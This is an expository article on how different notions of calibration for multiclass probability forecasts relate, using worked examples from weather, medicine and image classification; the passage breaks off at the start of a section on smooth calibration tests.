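# Whether calibration of top answers implies calibration across all possible outcomes

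## What it means for a forecast over several outcomes to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70 per cent of the days for which it gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A single day cannot show whether 70 per cent was the right figure. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) points out that the check needs all the days that received the same forecast.

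Many machine-learning models, such as those that grade tumours or sort photographs, give a probability to each of more than two possible outcomes. These probabilities sum to 1 and together form the model's probability vector. The outcome with the highest probability is the model's top answer, and that probability is its confidence. The usual check in machine learning compares the confidence with how often the top answer is right. A model can pass that check and still give wrong probabilities to all the other outcomes.

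*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from driving. An image contains either one living creature or none, and a classifier chooses between "no creature", "person" and "animal". For the same image, one classifier gives (no creature 0.9, person 0.1, animal 0) and another gives (no creature 0.9, person 0, animal 0.1). The top answer and its confidence are identical, so a test of the top answer alone cannot distinguish the two forecasts. They differ only in where they place the remaining 0.1, but this matters for driving because pedestrians and animals behave differently and driving norms near them differ too.

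### Which cases, and which frequency

Each of the main notions of calibration in the literature comes from two choices: which cases to group together and which frequency to check within each group. Gupta and Ramdas set out several of these notions in this way.

| Notion | Cases that form one group | Frequency that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | all cases with the same confidence | how often the top answer is right, whichever answer it was |
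| Top-label calibration | all cases with the same top answer and the same confidence | how often that answer is right |
| Classwise calibration | all cases that give one outcome the same probability, for each outcome in turn | how often that outcome occurs |
| Subset calibration | all cases that give one set of outcomes the same summed probability, for each set in turn | how often the outcome falls in the set |
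| Full-distribution calibration | all cases with the same probability vector | how often each outcome occurs |

In the driving example, confidence calibration groups both forecasts with every other forecast of confidence 0.9, including those where the top answer was "person". Full-distribution calibration keeps the two forecasts in separate groups. Among images that received (0.9, 0.1, 0), one in ten must show a person and none may show an animal.

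The size of the groups matters because errors inside a group can cancel. If a model is overconfident in one answer and underconfident in another, and assigns both the same confidence, the group's average confidence may still match its accuracy. Smaller groups allow less of this cancellation. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes full-distribution calibration as the strongest notion that can be defined using only the forecast and the outcome. A stronger notion must also group on the inputs, as multicalibration does.

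Because calibration depends on how days are grouped, two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain tomorrow, such as 60 per cent and 30 per cent. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that the two figures are compatible, since each is an average over a different set of days. Calibration is therefore a property of a forecaster's record and does not make any single number the "true" probability of the event.

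### Two outcomes, and three

With only two outcomes, classwise, top-label and full-distribution calibration are equivalent. If the probability of rain is 0.8, the probability of no rain has to be 0.2, so one number determines the whole vector. Grouping forecasts by the probability of rain, by the whole vector, or by the top answer and its confidence therefore produces the same groups.

Confidence calibration is the exception, and some of the literature gets this wrong. Vaicenavicius and colleagues list it among the conditions that are equivalent for two outcomes, and so do Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. Resin and colleagues class it as strictly weaker even for two outcomes, and a simple example shows that they are right. Suppose that on half of all days a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it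 rains on 90 per cent of those days. On the other half, the forecaster gives no rain a probability of 0.8, and 70 per cent of those days stay dry. The confidence is always 0.8 and the top answer is right 80 per cent of the time, so confidence calibration holds exactly. Yet the forecast probability of rain is always 0.1 too low, because it rains 90 per cent of the time when the forecast is 0.8 and 30 per cent of the time when it is 0.2. Confidence calibration misses these errors because it groups forecasts by confidence regardless of which outcome is the top answer, so the errors cancel.

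With three or more outcomes, the other notions also stop being equivalent. The top answer and its confidence fix only one entry of the vector, and the remaining outcomes can share the rest of the probability in any proportion. This is how the probabilities of "person" and "animal" could be swapped while the 0.9 stayed the same. A vector over K outcomes has K − 1 numbers that can vary freely, so any notion that groups forecasts by only one of them leaves the rest partly unchecked.

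### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid remarked that a forecaster who gave the long-term frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated. The same holds for any number of outcomes. A model that answers (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every flower in a collection with equal numbers of three species satisfies even full-distribution calibration, although it has learned nothing about how to tell the species apart.

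Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a forecaster is always calibrated across the full distribution if it groups the inputs by any feature and forecasts, for each group, the outcome frequencies that actually occur in it. With a single group, it reports the base rates, meaning the overall frequencies of the outcomes. With a separate group for every distinct input, it is the best forecaster possible. A given problem typically has infinitely many calibrated forecasters. Sharpness, meaning how far the forecasts move from the base rates towards 0 and 1, distinguishes the good ones from the useless ones. Accuracy, the share of top answers that are right, is a different quantity.

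Forecasters use proper scoring rules to judge calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule computes a penalty from the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

The oldest well-known score for forecasts over any number of classes comes from Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* scores each case by taking the squared difference between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and summing these over all outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Brier's illustration used ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time would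 have scored 0.42, despite matching the observed frequency. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful forecasts are, because it also matters how often the forecaster uses the extreme probability categories.

The Brier score is exactly the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the squared distance between each forecast vector and the outcome frequencies among the cases that received it. Refinement loss is the penalty that would remain if the forecaster had given those frequencies instead, and it comes from giving the same forecast to cases that turn out differently. Silva Filho and colleagues work through this decomposition for ten cases with three possible outcomes, where the model gives only two different vectors.

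| Forecast vector | Cases | Observed frequencies | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | 4 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 6 | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | 0.296 | 0.611 |
| Average over all ten | 10 | | 0.195 | 0.517 |

The total is 0.712, which the survey rounds to 0.71 = 0.19 + 0.52. Most of the calibration loss comes from the six cases in the lower row, where the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to an outcome that occurred once.

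The base rates in these ten cases are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A forecaster who always gave them would have no calibration loss and a refinement loss of 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. That total is better than the model's 0.712, even though the model separates the cases to some degree. Replacing each of the model's vectors with the outcome frequencies observed for that vector would lower its score to 0.517. The argument for recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities using held-out data, is that it can remove calibration loss without changing what the model has learned about telling cases apart.

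### Calibration error and bins

Real models are never perfectly calibrated. Calibration error measures how far off they are by averaging the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, under whichever notion of calibration one is checking. But a neural network rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, and a single prediction does not give a meaningful frequency. The standard remedy is binning, which groups predictions with similar probabilities.

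Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table, published by Cleve Hallenbeck in 1920, that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins of equal width. Fifteen of the forecasts were between 40 and 49 per cent, and rain followed 8 of them, or 53 per cent. With 45 per cent as the typical forecast in that bin, the gap is about 8 percentage points. The overall error is the average of the gaps over all bins, each weighted by its share of the forecasts, which is 15 out of 123 for this bin.

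For the top answer the same recipe gives the figure that most machine-learning papers report, the expected calibration error or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of cases, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of top answers in the bin that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in those answers. Other notions of calibration require grouping the forecasts differently and give different errors. On a toy set of 30 forecasts over three outcomes, with five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues obtain an error of 0.21 for the top answer and 0.18 when they compute the error separately for each outcome and average the three results.

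The measured calibration error also depends heavily on the bins. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case with two equally common inputs, one that always leads to the event and one that never does. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to the first and 0.499 to the second, its forecasts are very slightly better, but its exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. An odd number of equal-width bins puts both forecasts in the middle bin, so the measured error is 0 again. An even number puts a boundary between them, so the measured error is 0.499.

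The problem is milder in less contrived cases. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the error estimated with a fixed set of bins approaches a value no higher than the true error, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. But in their simulation with limited data, the estimated error of calibrated models was almost always above the true value of zero. A small ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own, especially since a forecaster who always gives the base rates also scores zero. Silva Filho and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting it together with a proper scoring rule.

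### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Weather forecasting was ideal for developing the study of calibration because each day's forecast could be checked the next day. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* reports that the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of public rain probabilities in 1965, which helped to build up very large sets of forecasts for evaluation. With only two possible outcomes, rain or no rain, checking the probability of rain also checks the probability of no rain, because the two add up to one.

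Machine learning researchers applied calibration to problems with many outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were poorly calibrated and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often fixed this. It treated a network's output as a pair, the predicted class and its confidence, and required that about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 be correct. This definition leaves out the probabilities assigned to the other classes. Psychologists had already looked only at confidence in the 1970s, but the paper made this the default in machine learning.

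*Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) attributes the popularity of confidence calibration to the simple question it addresses, whether one can trust the top score, and adds that calibration across all outcomes is often impractical to measure when there are more than four. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, observe that existing assessments often focus on particular aspects, such as the top class or each class separately. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026), which deals with language models that assign several labels to a text, still begins its review of calibration measures with confidence calibration and ECE.

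### The names

Resin and colleagues describe a "perplexing variety of names", some of which are misleading. Guo and colleagues called their top-answer condition "perfect calibration", but Vaicenavicius and colleagues objected, with good reason, that it is much weaker than calibration of the whole probability vector.

The term "top-label" causes the most trouble because papers use it for two different conditions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses "top-label or argmax calibration" for the condition of Guo and colleagues, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls it "top-label confidence" calibration. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label calibration" for the stricter requirement that each answer, when it is the top one, be right as often as its confidence implies. Resin and colleagues call that stricter requirement "class-wise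 confidence calibration". A small top-label error reported in a paper may therefore refer to either condition, and readers can tell which only from the formula. Gupta and Ramdas's usage, with "confidence calibration" for the weaker condition, is preferable because it gives each condition its own name.

"Marginal calibration" also has two meanings. Some authors use it to mean classwise calibration. Resin and colleagues use it for a much weaker condition, which involves no grouping and requires only that the average probability given to each outcome equal that outcome's overall frequency.

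Full-distribution calibration has the most names, though they cause less confusion. Gupta and Ramdas call it canonical calibration, Silva Filho and colleagues call it multiclass calibration, and Resin and colleagues call it auto-calibration. Others call it strong calibration, distribution calibration, or just "calibration". The last can mislead, because many other papers use "calibration" to mean calibration of the top answer alone.

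## Calibration of the top answer

Someone who sees only a model's top answer and its confidence can check them at two levels of detail. Write c(x) for the top answer on case x, h(x) for the confidence, and Y for the outcome that occurs. Gupta and Ramdas define confidence calibration as

P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X)

and top-label calibration as

P(Y = c(X) | c(X), h(X)) = h(X).

The vertical bar means "among cases that share the values that follow". Confidence calibration therefore pools all cases with confidence 0.6, while top-label calibration separates those where the model answers "cat" from those where it answers "dog".

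Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. To see this, take all cases with confidence q and sort them by top answer. The overall share of right answers is a weighted average of the shares in the separate piles:

P(Y = c(X) | h(X) = q) = Σₗ P(c(X) = l | h(X) = q) × P(Y = l | c(X) = l, h(X) = q)

If top-label calibration holds, the last factor equals q for every answer l. The weights sum to 1, so the sum is q. The converse fails because a weighted average can equal q even when the values being averaged do not.

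By the same reasoning, confidence error can never be larger than top-label error, because gaps of opposite sign in different piles cancel in confidence error but add up in top-label error.

### Passing both tests with the wrong distribution

Suppose a model assigns the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) to three outcomes in every case, while the outcomes occur in proportions 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The top answer and its confidence never change, so both tests have only one group to check. In that group the top answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so both errors are exactly zero. Yet the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to an outcome that never happens and zero to one that happens 40 per cent of the time.

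So even the stricter form of top-answer calibration does not imply calibration across all outcomes. More data would not reveal the miscalibration, because both formulas include only the highest probability. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is affected by it, with a calibration loss here of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

Because of this gap, the confidence error can also be manipulated. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a method that lowers the error without making the forecasts more useful, by replacing every top probability with the model's overall accuracy and the other entries with smaller random numbers. The top-label test would usually detect the uniform confidence, since accuracy tends to differ from one answer to another, but it would not detect the random numbers.

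*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a forecaster can also sometimes improve the expected confidence error on a finite sample by misreporting, because the error depends on which answer is on top. If the top answer has true probability q, the expected squared error includes a chance term of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for q = 0.5 and only 0.09 for q = 0.1. With ten possible outcomes, a forecaster could therefore do better by putting an outcome of true probability 0.1 on top, with a confidence barely above 0.1, than by honestly naming one of probability 0.5. The paper corrects this by adding the share of wrong top answers, divided by the number of cases. This turns q(1 − q) into 1 − q², which is lowest when the top answer is the likeliest outcome. The correction is at most 1/n for n cases, so the problem fades as the sample grows.

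### Two patients with the same confidence

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the difference between the two notions with two equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Share of patients | Top answer | Confidence | How often the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | disease 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | disease 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Half of the patients with confidence 0.6 are told "disease 1", which is right with frequency 0.2, and the other half are told "disease 2", which is right with frequency 1.0. Across both groups, the top answer is right with frequency 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, so the confidence error is 0. The top-label error is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4, because 0.6 is far too high for patients told "disease 1" and far too low for patients told "disease 2".

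The argument for top-label calibration starts with a patient whose doctor says that disease D is the most likely diagnosis, with probability 0.6, and that this score is confidence calibrated. The patient can conclude that, among all people who received some diagnosis with probability 0.6, 60 per cent have the disease their doctor named. But the patient wants to know how many of the people told "disease D, 0.6" have D. Similarly, a doctor who recommends invasive treatment whenever a model gives grade III cancer a probability of 95 per cent needs to know how many of those patients have grade III cancer. Confidence calibration would group them with patients whom the model placed in grade I with equal confidence.

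The argument is convincing for anyone who acts on a particular answer, but weaker where only the total number of errors matters. If a hospital sends every case with confidence below 0.7 to a specialist, it can predict from the table that 40 per cent of the referred diagnoses will be wrong and plan staffing accordingly. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) defends confidence calibration on such grounds, naming three uses that need only a single confidence value: abstaining on doubtful cases, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and choosing which cases to label next. For these uses, it calls stronger notions of calibration "both difficult and useless".

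"Useless" is too strong. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that accept or refuse cases at a confidence threshold, argues the opposite, that a thresholded decision needs top-label calibration. The right view depends on whether all errors are equally serious and whether the mix of answers stays stable. In the two-patient example, suppose type a grows from half of all patients to 80 per cent. Accuracy at confidence 0.6 then falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36, even though accuracy within each type is unchanged. A top-label calibrated model would have stayed calibrated, because its calibration does not depend on overconfidence in one answer offsetting underconfidence in another.

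Gupta and Ramdas see no justification for ignoring the top answer when the patient knows it. By the same logic, a patient who sees all the probabilities should ask about people who received the same ones. The patient's age and symptoms are relevant too. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that a model may be overconfident on one type of input and underconfident on another, and that averaging over inputs with equal confidence scores hides both errors. Gupta and Ramdas stop at the top answer because calibrating the whole vector of probabilities is impractical with more than a few outcomes. Top-label calibration is best understood as a compromise for people who receive one answer and one number.

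### Grouping by the true class is something else

Some studies report calibration class by class but group cases by their true class. The true class is unknown when a prediction is made, so these figures don't measure how far a given prediction can be trusted. They can also show large gaps between confidence and accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a content filter marks ten messages as harmful with confidence 0.8, and eight of them are harmful. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated on these messages. But when the messages are grouped by true class, the eight harmful ones have an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.2, and the two harmless ones have an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.8.

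*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports a calibration error of 0.030 for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. The gap shows that the model flags too much, but to find out how far to trust a flag, one would have to group the items by the model's verdict.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their formula for class-by-class error conditions on the predicted class, but their estimate uses the cases that carry the label. The study still found a practical problem. The overall calibration error looked low, but setting aside the most uncertain cases lowered one leading model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without, from 0.739 to an average of 0.705.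 The result varied widely between conditions.

### How large the difference is in practice

In 2021, Gupta and Ramdas compared the two errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the 10,000 test images and sorted them into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and overall accuracy was almost exactly the same. But, as in the two-patient example, the overall figure averaged over large differences. Accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

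Those two figures probably rest on few images. Nearly 92 per cent of the test images fell in the highest bin, leaving roughly 800 for all the others. That is an average of about 100 images per bin, or ten for each predicted class within a bin. With ten images and a true accuracy of 0.55, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about 0.16 in either direction, so some extreme values are likely among ten classes.

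The evidence is firmer in the highest bin, where the overall gap was about 0.01 but the gap for one predicted class was about 0.05. That class made up roughly 8 per cent of all test images, or about 800, so chance would typically shift its accuracy by only about 0.01.

Across four network designs, top-label error was often two to three times confidence error, depending on the design and the number of bins, which ranged from 5 to 25. After recalibration, top-label error was still clearly higher than confidence error in most cases. The absolute errors were small. With 15 bins, the networks' top-label error before recalibration was between 0.023 and 0.029.

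The ratio should be interpreted cautiously because limited data can push a measured error above its true value. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on forecasts with two outcomes, and most of those that used the same cases for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials. Top-label error is more prone to this because its groups are smaller. Splitting a bin into ten equal groups raises the average gap due to chance by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so a perfectly calibrated model with ten equally common answers would appear to have a top-label error about three times its confidence error. Noise could therefore produce a ratio as large as the one Gupta and Ramdas found, and the large gap for one class in the highest bin is better evidence that the two notions differ in practice. The ratio and the class gap are both 2021 measurements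 on small image classifiers and don't provide an estimate for current models.

Both meanings of "top-label" also appear in Python libraries. An older version of TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error* documentation uses the term for confidence error, while MAPIE uses it as Gupta and Ramdas do.

### The second answer and beyond

The same check can be extended to the second-highest probability, the third, and so on down to rank K. Gupta and Ramdas credit this idea to *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines* (Kartik Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020). Top-K confidence calibration requires that, at each rank up to K, answers given probability q are right a fraction q of the time. Gupta and Ramdas propose top-K-label calibration, which requires this separately for each outcome that appears at each rank.

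The model that always gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) fails either version with K = 2, because its second answer has a probability of 0.4 but is never right. This makes top-K calibration useful for shortlists, such as three possible diagnoses for a doctor to investigate. But it checks each rank separately, so it is weaker than full-distribution calibration even when K covers every outcome.

### Many yes-or-no problems

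Each of these notions amounts to a set of claims about yes-or-no events, so a method that recalibrates yes-or-no forecasts can handle those claims one at a time. Gupta and Ramdas call this a multiclass-to-binary reduction.

| Notion | Number of problems | Cases used in each | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | all | Was the top answer right? |
| Top-label | L | those with one particular top answer | Did that outcome occur? |
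| Top-K confidence | K | all | Was the answer at this rank right? |
| Top-K-label | K × L | those with one particular outcome at this rank | Did that outcome occur? |

Classwise calibration also fits the scheme, with one problem per outcome and every case included in each problem. Full-distribution calibration doesn't, because it requires the frequencies of all the outcomes to match the forecast probabilities at once for each vector. Hegazy and colleagues object that such reductions presume what the forecast is for. This is fair, because each row of the table fixes in advance the one question the recalibrated number can be used to answer.

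Gupta and Ramdas solve each problem by histogram binning. For top-label calibration, they take the held-out cases in which the model gave a particular top answer, sort them by confidence, and divide them into equal bins. The share of right answers in each bin then replaces the original confidence. If a model named disease D in 500 held-out cases, bins of 50 would give ten possible confidence values. If 35 of the 50 patients in one bin had the disease, the model would report 0.7 for every future patient who falls in that bin. Binning doesn't change the top answer, so accuracy stays the same.

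The method has a guarantee that holds for any data distribution, provided that future cases come from the same one. With at least k held-out cases in every bin, the expected top-label error is at most √(1/(2k)), plus a negligible term for breaking ties. Fifty cases per bin give a bound of 0.1, and 150 give about 0.06. These worst-case limits are looser than the errors of 0.023 to 0.029 that the CIFAR-10 networks had before any adjustment. The guarantee for every combination of answer and confidence is looser still. With 5,000 held-out cases and 50 per bin, each reported confidence could be off by up to 0.28, and even this limit holds only with 90 per cent probability.

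In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments, top-label histogram binning reduced the average top-label error on CIFAR-10 to 0.018–0.021. Error in the worst group fell much more, from 0.275–0.771 to 0.071–0.107. On CIFAR-100, the average error rose from 0.103–0.127 to 0.129–0.145, probably because there was too little data. Only 5,000 held-out images were available for 100 separate problems, one per class, and one class was the top answer just 31 times. Gupta and Ramdas expect the method to compete well when there are at least 200 held-out cases per class and 20 per bin. They also advise fixing the number of cases per bin and letting the number of bins vary, so that a rare answer gets a few reliable bins.

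This need for data is the best practical argument for confidence calibration. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* uses the example of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, where a held-out set of 25,000 images contains only 25 of each class. If all the images are pooled and the only question is whether the top answer was right, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy provides 20,000 right answers and 5,000 wrong ones to learn from. Histogram binning on the pooled cases cut the average confidence error of a family of ResNet networks from 15.3 to 0.55 per cent. With 10,450 classes, it cut the error of one small network from 12.3 to 0.17 per cent. Confidence error pools all the classes, however, so errors in different classes could cancel out and not show up in these figures.

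## Calibration of each outcome and of each set of outcomes

A doctor who suspects a particular disease wants to know whether the model's probability for that disease is right, even when another disease is the top answer. Classwise calibration covers this case. For every outcome i and every probability q, it requires

P(Y = i | pᵢ(X) = q) = q

where pᵢ(X) is the probability that the model gives to outcome i. If a model gives many patients a 10 per cent chance of disease D, one in ten of them must have D, however the model divides the other 90 per cent.

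Zadrozny and Elkan proposed this condition in 2002 for classifiers that treat each class as a yes-or-no problem, "this class or any other". The obvious way to achieve it is to correct the probabilities for each class separately, but the corrected probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2. Dividing each by 1.2 makes them add up to 1 but changes the 0.5 to about 0.42. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond temperature scaling* that the rescaled probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

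The same paper proposed classwise-ECE, which computes the binned error for each class and averages the results. Its value depends heavily on the number of classes. For any single prediction, the gaps between the probabilities and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others) add up to at most 2, so the average over K classes cannot exceed 2/K. With 1,000 classes, even the worst possible model scores 0.002 or less.

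A network can do well on confidence calibration and still fail classwise calibration. Kull and colleagues took an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10 and applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. They then drew 10,000 sets of imaginary labels from the network's own probabilities, so that the network was calibrated for these labels by construction. The confidence error was higher than with the real labels in 170 of these sets (p = 0.017), so the test did not reject confidence calibration at the 1 per cent level, though it would have at the more usual 5 per cent level. The same test rejected classwise calibration with a p-value below 0.0001. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin and those for another class in the opposite direction, and a single number cannot correct both. The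 test shows that the classwise errors were real, but not that they were large.

### Neither condition implies the other

Classwise calibration does not imply confidence calibration. A footnote in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues gives a counterexample with 40 cases and three outcomes, although the survey describes confidence, classwise and full-distribution calibration as increasingly strong.

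| Forecast vector | Cases | Times each outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

Every outcome is calibrated. The first outcome has a probability of 0.3 in the top and bottom rows, where it occurs in 6 of 20 cases, and 0.4 in the two middle rows, where it occurs in 8 of 20. The second has a probability of 0.3 in the first two rows (6 of 20) and 0.6 in the last two (12 of 20). The third has a different probability in each row, and its frequency in that row equals that probability.

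Confidence calibration nevertheless fails. The model has a confidence of 0.4 in the first two rows, where its top answers are the third outcome and the first outcome respectively. These answers are right 4 times in the first row and 3 times in the second, which is 7 of 20, or 35 per cent. Classwise calibration does not detect this error because it groups the second row with the third, where the first outcome also has a probability of 0.4 but is not the top answer. The first outcome occurs too rarely in the second row and too often in the third, so the two errors cancel.

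The converse also fails. The earlier model that always gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a perfectly calibrated top answer, but its other two probabilities are wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues call cases like their own rare, which is reasonable for exact counterexamples, but the three notions still can't be ordered so that each implies the next. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) more accurately describes confidence and classwise calibration as each necessary, but not sufficient, for full-distribution calibration.

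### Is it a cat or a dog?

Calibration of each outcome does not guarantee calibration of each set of outcomes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) considers a classifier whose only animal classes are "cat" and "dog", and a user who wants to know whether an image shows an animal. The natural forecast is the sum of the two probabilities, which can be miscalibrated even when each probability is calibrated separately.

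Subset calibration rules this out. It requires that, for every set T of outcomes, when the forecast probabilities of the outcomes in T sum to q, the actual outcome is in T a fraction q of the time. The following example has four equally common forecasts over cat, dog, car and tree.

| Forecast (cat, dog, car, tree) | True frequencies | Forecast for "animal" | Frequency of "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
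| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.0, 0.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The forecast for each class is calibrated. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows, where its actual frequencies are 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4. It gives "cat" 0.1 in the last two rows, where the frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The other three classes work the same way. But the forecast for "animal" is wrong by 0.2 in every row, and when the model gives "animal" a probability of 0.2, its actual frequency is 0.

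In the first row, the probabilities of cat and dog are both 0.1 too high. Classwise calibration averages the cat error with an opposite error in the second row, and the dog error with an opposite error in the third. When the two probabilities are added, only the first row has a forecast of 0.8, so no other row offsets its combined error of 0.2.

Checking the top answer does not reveal the error either. Two outcomes tie at 0.4 in every row. If the model chooses between them by coin toss, its top answer is right 40 per cent of the time, both overall and for each of the four answers separately. The model therefore satisfies confidence, top-label and classwise calibration, but its probabilities for animals are still miscalibrated.

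Checking a few sets is not enough either. A set and its complement give the same yes-or-no question, so four outcomes give seven distinct questions, four about single outcomes and three about pairs. In this example, "cat or car" and "cat or tree" are perfectly calibrated, and only "cat or dog" fails. In general, K outcomes give 2^(K−1) − 1 questions, which is 511 for ten outcomes and more than 10^300 for 1,000.

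With three outcomes, classwise and subset calibration are equivalent. Any pair is the complement of a single outcome, so if the probability of that outcome is calibrated, the probability of the pair is too. The 40 cases above therefore satisfy subset calibration, although their confidence is wrong. Subset calibration covers every fixed set of outcomes, but the top answer changes from one forecast to the next.

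### One template for all these notions

So far each notion has been a rule for grouping cases. Weighted calibration expresses the same rules as tests on the prediction errors, which makes it easier to compare their strength and their cost. Let v be the probability vector and y the outcome written as a vector, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The prediction error is y − v. A test w looks only at the forecast v and gives each outcome a weight between −1 and 1. For a chosen family W of tests, the weighted calibration error is

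max over w in W of |E[⟨w(v), y − v⟩]|

where the angle brackets mean multiplying each outcome's error by its weight and adding up the results, and E is the average over all cases. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum obtain the familiar notions by restricting the tests, and subset calibration fits the same pattern.

| Notion | Outcomes that receive a weight | What the weight may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the top answer | the confidence |
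| Top-label | the top answer | the confidence and which outcome is on top |
| Classwise | one fixed outcome | its probability |
| Subset | all outcomes in one fixed set, equally | the summed probability of the set |
| Full-distribution | all outcomes, separately | the whole vector |

A weight of 1 when the confidence is 0.4 and 0 otherwise selects the group used in the earlier definition of confidence calibration. The test that finds the largest error gives a weight of 1 wherever the event happens more often than forecast and −1 wherever it happens less often. Gopalan and Hu show that, for yes-or-no forecasts, this test gives the exact calibration error. In the animal example, it gives cat and dog a weight of 1 when their summed probability is 0.5 and −1 when it is 0.8 or 0.2. The result is 0.2, the average gap.

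The template comes from *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022), where the tests also range over groups of inputs. Even very simple tests can detect miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the other half, when the true chances are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. With a constant weight, the errors cancel because the average forecast is right. Using the forecast as the weight gives 0.5 × (0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.3) = −0.12, which reveals the overconfidence. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), a work in complexity theory, adopts the template for predictors with many outcomes.

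### From hard thresholds to smooth tests

Subset calibration is hard to check one set at a time because there are so many sets. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum relax it to projected smooth calibration, which an algorithm can check without listing the sets.

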